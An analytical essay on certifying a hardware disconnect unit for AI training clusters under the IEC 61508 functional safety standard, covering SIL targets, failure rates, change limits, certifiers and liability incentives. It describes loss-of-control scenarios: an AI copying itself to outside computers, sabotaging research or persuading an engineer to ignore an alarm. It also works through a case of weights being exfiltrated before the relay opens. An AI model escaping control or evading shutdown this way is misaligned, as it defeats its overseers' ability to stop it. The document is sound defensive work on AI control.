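The reactor's hazardous event is a burst vessel, but losing control of an AI is much harder to define. A model might copy itself to outside computers, sabotage the research it is helping with, or persuade an engineer to ignore an alarm, and the next model may find other ways to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, makes this objection to classical risk assessment as a whole. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but frontier AI developers can't, because their systems have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended environments.

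A bad specification undermines all the work that follows it. Britain's HSE analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) reports that in 60% of them, the failure was "built in" before the system entered use. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, an HSE paper on the draft of IEC 61508, suggests that most of the failures may have begun with an inadequate specification, but warns that 34 incidents are too few to be statistically significant.

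However, the disconnect unit's specification can name narrow events instead of listing everything an AI might do wrong. Examples are "the cluster keeps computing after an authorised person has ordered it to stop" and "data leaves the cluster after the control room has withdrawn its signal". An inspector can tell whether either has happened without understanding the model. Similarly, the pressure trip acts at 10 bar whether the cause is a failed pump or the wrong ingredient.

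Narrowly defined events don't cover harm the AI does before someone gives the command, or harm that continues on other computers. The first premise therefore holds for hardware that acts on power and data, but not for a device that has to recognise "dangerous behaviour".

### Risk targets without an accident record

To find the integrity level a function needs, engineers divide the tolerable frequency of the accident by the frequency of demands:

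required PFD = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once every five years without protection, and the company tolerates this only once every 10,000 years. If a single safety function provides all the protection, it needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

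Other industries have figures for the tolerable frequency. According to Lundteigen, offshore companies often allow the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. It also cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

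Both numbers are guesses for the disconnect unit. The table shows the PFD and SIL that result from some of these guesses, assuming that nothing else protects against the accident. Where a result falls on the edge of a band, the table gives the stricter level, as Lundteigen does.

| Tolerable frequency of a failed disconnection | One demand in 50 years | One demand in 10 years | One demand in 2 years |
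|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.05 (SIL 1) | 0.01 (SIL 2) | 0.002 (SIL 2) |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.001 (SIL 3) | 0.0002 (SIL 3) |
| Once in 100,000 years | 0.0005 (SIL 3) | 0.0001 (SIL 4) | 0.00002 (SIL 4) |

A reasonable person could defend any of these nine combinations. They cover all four levels, and the required PFD varies by a factor of 2,500.

There is no accident record to narrow the range. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face and three other firms, provide some data, but nobody outside the companies knows how much comparable testing went well. If the incidents count as two demands, 20 cluster-years of similar testing would imply about one demand per cluster every ten years, and 2,000 cluster-years would imply about one every thousand years. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases rely on voluntary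 reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention and miss more probable or more serious ones.

Even a good record would soon be out of date. Thirty cluster-years without a demand would show, with 70% confidence, that demands occur on average less than once every 25 cluster-years. That estimate would be useful for a fleet of identical reactors. But *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that past failures may not predict future risks when capabilities advance quickly, and the record could be irrelevant to a new model.

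One reply is that nuclear engineers estimated the risk of a catastrophe without data from many past catastrophes. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from this study. But a reactor analyst can look up how often pumps and valves fail, whereas an analyst of AI escapes would have to ask experts for nearly every number, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that well-calibrated expert estimates are hard to get. They describe a newer method that gives each risk a probability band instead of a single probability and documents the assumptions behind it. Since a SIL is also a band, this could be precise enough, but only if the experts' estimates differ by much less than a factor of 2,500.

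A convention could replace the missing demand rate. According to Brazendale, the 1995 draft of the standard did not allow owners to claim a demand rate below one in ten years for an ordinary control system unless the system had been through the standard's own process. A model's training and software safeguards haven't been through that process, so by the same rule the cluster's owner would have to assume at least one demand every ten years, which rules out the first column of the table. This would stop owners from using the AI's expected behavior to justify a less dependable disconnect, although it wouldn't measure the risk.

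The tolerable frequency is a political choice, and engineers have long treated it as partly outside their job. Brazendale calls the appropriate level of safety a legal issue beyond the standard's scope, and IEC's 2025 draft still doesn't specify a SIL for any particular function. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates in high-risk uses, and for standards bodies to then turn the results into enforceable requirements. It says that no major jurisdiction has begun this process, and that no consensus exists, so the process would have to create one.

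AI companies have not filled the gap. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends expressing risk tolerance as probability times severity and finds that no AI developer explicitly does so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model gains certain capabilities. A company can use a threshold to decide when it needs a disconnect unit, but not to decide whether the unit may fail once in 100 demands or once in 10,000.

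The second premise therefore fails on engineering grounds. A certifier can still calculate the unit's PFD, but can't say that it is low enough. A legislature could settle this by requiring SIL 2 or SIL 3, provided it admits that the choice is a judgement.

### Failure rates for the hardware

Ansari complains that policy papers mention hardware kill switches and on-chip metering without addressing whether anyone can build them, what they would cost, and which attackers they could withstand. The third premise clearly fails for on-chip controls that have no working prototype. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar point about AI safeguards in general, many of which are too new to have a record in real use.

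The disconnect unit is in a better position because breakers, relays and industrial controllers have long records. However, probably few of the breaker records come from loads like a training cluster, whose power draw can swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. The 1995 draft would have allowed claims of SIL 3 and 4 only for components already used many times in similar conditions. The same rule would be sensible for the disconnect unit. Its manufacturer could claim SIL 2 at first and wait for data from working clusters before claiming more. The failure rates would still cover only accidental failures, so security needs separate evidence.

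### Constant change in an AI cluster

Lundteigen says that a process plant typically operates for 10 to 30 years. During that time, even replacing a transmitter with one with a different measuring range may require engineers to revisit the hazard analysis.

An AI cluster changes much faster than the systems that functional safety certification usually covers. Its staff may change software every day, the model every few weeks and the chips every few years. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. If IEC 61508's modification procedure applied to every change, each one would need an impact analysis. If a cluster had 300 changes a year and each analysis took four hours, the work would take 1,200 hours, or about three-quarters of one engineer's working year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but an engineer who has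 found "no effect" 300 times may not look closely at the next change.

Most of these changes can't affect whether a breaker opens, so the owner can sort them in advance:

| Change | Possible effect | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update to the model | None on the unit | Record it |
| Much more capable model | People may have less time to react | Review the hazard analysis |
| New job scheduler | Stopped jobs may resume after a reset | Check the restart procedure |
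| More servers | The current may exceed the breaker's rating | Recalculate the load |
| New battery or generator | Power may bypass the breaker | Trace the cables and do a complete test |
| Faster external data link | Data may escape before the relay opens | Recheck the time limits |
| New firmware in the unit | Any part of the function may change | Repeat the validation and inform the certifier |

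A change elsewhere, such as the faster data link, can defeat a unit that nobody has touched. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, take up 1 terabyte, and the cluster's external links carry 400 gigabits per second. Copying the weights out takes at least 20 seconds. If the control room withdraws its signal just as the copying starts, the unit disconnects the cluster within 12 seconds, before the copy is complete. If the owner then doubles the capacity of the links, the copying takes 10 seconds and the weights are gone before the relay opens, even though the unit still performs exactly as certified.

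The certificate should therefore set limits on the cluster as well as the unit, such as a maximum current, a maximum external data rate and no power source downstream of the breaker. Changes within those limits wouldn't need a new assessment. Similarly, a chemical company can make several products in one reactor, as long as none raises the pressure faster than the trip was designed for. Some limits can be physical. If the external links can't carry more than 400 gigabits per second, no software update can raise the data rate above that.

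Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each finding in an AI audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would combine periodic in-depth assessments, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the disconnect unit, a monitor could check the data rate and firmware version every minute, and people could review the hazard analysis at each major model release.

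With such limits, the fourth premise holds for what the unit does, but it is less secure on whether that protection is still sufficient, because no gauge can measure a model's capability the way one measures pressure. The reviewer of the hazard analysis therefore has to judge whether a new model needs a shorter time limit.

### Access for a competent certifier

Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually give outside assessors access through individually negotiated contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. That is a serious obstacle to auditing a model. Assessing the disconnect unit requires much less access, mainly to the unit, its documents and test records, and the cables, which the assessor must be able to trace.

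Finding a competent certifier may be harder. Functional safety certifiers understand breakers and controllers but may not know how quickly a model could misuse a network link, while AI auditors may never have seen a proof test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations that lack some of the necessary skills use subcontractors or form consortia. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They propose an oversight body, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

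The fifth premise could soon hold for owners who cooperate. The others would simply go without a certificate, unless a law required one.

### The precedent of programmable controllers

Early experience gave some basis for the doubts about programmable controllers in the 1980s. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that companies planned the change badly, specified safety requirements inadequately, had poor procedures for validating software, and kept documents that didn't match the installed plant. *Implementing programmable safety shutdown systems*, an article in the trade journal Hydrocarbon Processing, adds worries about unpredictable failures, faults with widespread effects, and needless shutdowns.

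HSE published a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and detailed guidelines in 1987. German and American organisations developed their own guidance, and the work led to IEC 61508 in 1998. The new rules answered the main doubts one at a time:

| Doubt in the 1980s | Measure that answered it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can test everything a program might do | Control how people specify, write and check the software, as well as testing it |
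| Nobody can calculate the probability of a software fault | Require stricter development methods at higher SILs |
| A fault can stay hidden for years | Have the controller test itself frequently |
| A small edit can introduce a new fault | Authorise, record and analyse every change |
| One failure can disable both control and protection | Keep the two systems separate |

Brazendale attributes the growing acceptance of computers in safety roles to their successful operation and to written good practice. Some experts remained sceptical. Thomas (2017) asked in a public lecture, *Safety-Critical Systems*, whether the software standards are based on sound computer science.

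This history is encouraging in that engineers found a way to certify devices without knowing the probability of a software fault, which they had thought they needed. Regulators might similarly be able to certify AI control hardware without a measured demand rate for AI emergencies.

The parallel does not hold because engineers in the 1980s were using new controllers to manage familiar hazards. They knew what happened when a vessel burst, and they could compare the new controllers with relay systems that did the same job. The disconnect unit uses an established type of breaker, but the hazard it guards against is new. The measures in the table would help to make the receiver's software dependable, but they would not show how often the unit will be needed.

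Owners also have less reason to want a disconnect unit. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, companies adopted programmable safety systems mainly because they did more and saved money. A disconnect unit earns its owner nothing in normal operation and occasionally stops the cluster when nothing is wrong.

The other difference is how much time regulators have. Seventeen years passed between HSE's booklet and IEC 61508, and *Safety critical systems* (Bell, 2017) traces the development of such standards over 35 years. AI capabilities change within months, so regulators can't wait for a comparable period of experience. But they can start from IEC 61508, because it already applies to equipment without a standard of its own.

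### A certification file for the disconnect unit

The table below shows what a file for one installed unit could look like, assuming the version with two breakers and parts that meet the standard's fault tolerance rules for SIL 2. The PFD includes the network relay.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Product | Two breakers in the same supply line, one network relay, one receiver and one controller, with hardware and firmware versions |
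| Equipment under control | One named cluster with all its power supplies and external data links |
| Safety function | Disconnect power and data within two seconds of a valid stop command, or of the supervisory signal having been absent for ten seconds |
| Safe state | No power and no external connection until an authorised person resets the unit and someone restarts the cluster |
| Dependability | PFD of 0.003 with complete yearly tests, or 0.0058 if yearly tests find 90% of hidden faults and a complete test follows every ten years |
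| Grade | SIL 2 for no more than one demand a year |
| Limits of use | Breakers between the backup supply and the computers, a maximum current, and at most 400 gigabits per second of external data capacity |
| Evidence | Failure analysis, fault injection, software review, and a dated test at the site |
| Reasons for lapse | An overdue proof test, unreviewed firmware, or a new power source or data link |
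| Exclusions | Deliberate interference, which needs a security certificate and inspections |

A certifier with this evidence could sign the following claims today:

- When a valid stop command reaches the receiver, the unit disconnects the cluster within two seconds.
- Accidental hardware faults will prevent this on about three commands in 1,000, if the owner tests the unit as specified.
- If the unit loses its own power, it disconnects the cluster.
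- The manufacturer's development process met the requirements for SIL 2.
- On the day of the site test, the assessors found no power or data path around the unit.

The certifier could not sign these:

- Someone will notice the danger and send the command in time.
- Disconnecting the cluster will end the danger.
- The time limits will be short enough for the owner's next model.
- SIL 2 is high enough for the risk.

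Whether people send the command in time and whether disconnection ends the danger matter far more than the unit's probability of failure on demand (PFD). Suppose people send the command in time in 90% of emergencies, the unit then works in 99.7% of cases, and disconnection ends the danger in 80% of those because no copy of the AI is running elsewhere. The arrangement then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.997 × 0.8, or about 72%, of emergencies. The certified unit has a risk reduction factor of 333, but the whole arrangement has one of about 3.5. A perfect unit would raise the success rate only from 71.8% to 72%. On these assumptions, the owner should spend any additional money on detection.

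Strict assessors might object to grading the unit separately. IEC counts a critical step by a human operator as part of the safety system, and under its 2025 draft, part of a safety function gets no final SIL. The manufacturer could answer that the function is "disconnect on command", and that machine builders likewise assess emergency stops from the button press onward. This answer is acceptable as long as the certificate clearly states where the function begins.

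### Supporters and critics of safety-critical standards for AI

Some researchers want AI companies to adopt the methods of nuclear power and aviation much more fully. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts today's arms-race reasoning about AI with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought decisions about acceptable risk had to account for public attitudes and values. He also distinguished individual risk from societal risk, which today usually means the probability of an event with many deaths. AI emergencies mainly pose societal risk, so a legislature shouldn't simply copy another industry's acceptable-risk figure for individual workers.

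Supporters also argue that following a safety standard has practical value even if the risk target is a guess, because the owner has to write down what the unit must do, test it and keep records. A complete test would find a battery connected downstream of the breakers whether the target was SIL 1 or SIL 4.

Critics fear false assurance above all. Brazendale, who presents the draft standard favourably, warns of a "great danger" in playing "the numbers game" with reliability figures. Brundage and colleagues, who support AI audits, worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. A minister who hears that a cluster has a SIL 2 disconnect may conclude that the AI is under control. The owner may also take more risks. With an overall risk reduction factor of 3.5, an owner who responded to the certificate by running four times as many dangerous experiments would leave the public worse off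 than with no unit. The certificate should therefore give the claims that the certifier could not sign the same prominence as the others.

The cost of certification is a weaker objection for large clusters. If certification cost €500,000 and the manufacturer sold 20 units, each buyer would pay €25,000, which is very little for a company with thousands of AI chips but a lot for a university. Needless shutdowns would cost more. If computing time is worth $2 per chip per hour, shutting down a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day loses $4.8 million. Regulators should therefore expect owners to press for longer time limits and fewer tests.

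Mandatory certification could also protect established suppliers. Three companies did most SIL certifications in 2022, and manufacturers that already know the process would have an advantage over a new firm with a better design. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying the function, the time limit and the PFD without naming a technology or a certifier. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 can also apply to custom and low-volume products.

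### Liability protection and insurance

Lawmakers could encourage disconnect units without making them compulsory. For example, a law could limit an owner's liability after an accident if the owner had a certified unit and had tested it on time. Owners could then decide whether the protection was worth the cost. The protection should apply only to claims that the disconnection hardware was inadequate. Otherwise, an owner who ignored warnings for a day before sending the stop command could escape liability because the breaker then opened in 1.2 seconds.

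Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of legal protection, for people who do safety research or audits in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practice to qualify, and the law would have to ensure that victims still had someone to sue. The protection might cover an inspector whose test accidentally shuts down a cluster.

Insurers could require a witnessed yearly proof test as a condition of cover, or charge less for a unit with a good record. They could also revise their terms in response to new evidence faster than a legislature could amend a law. But insurers lack an accident record to work from, as everyone else does, and Brundage and colleagues say that governments still have to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. Insurance also gives a weak incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an accident causes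 $100 billion in damage, the premium reflects only 1% of the harm.

Governments can also create incentives through their own purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend including AI audits in public procurement, with stricter requirements for health and defence, and requiring frontier AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A health ministry could require a tested disconnect unit, and a fallback for its hospitals, when it buys computing services. None of these incentives would reach a privately funded company that trains an unreleased model, sells nothing to governments and is willing to go without insurance, so covering such a company would take a legal requirement.
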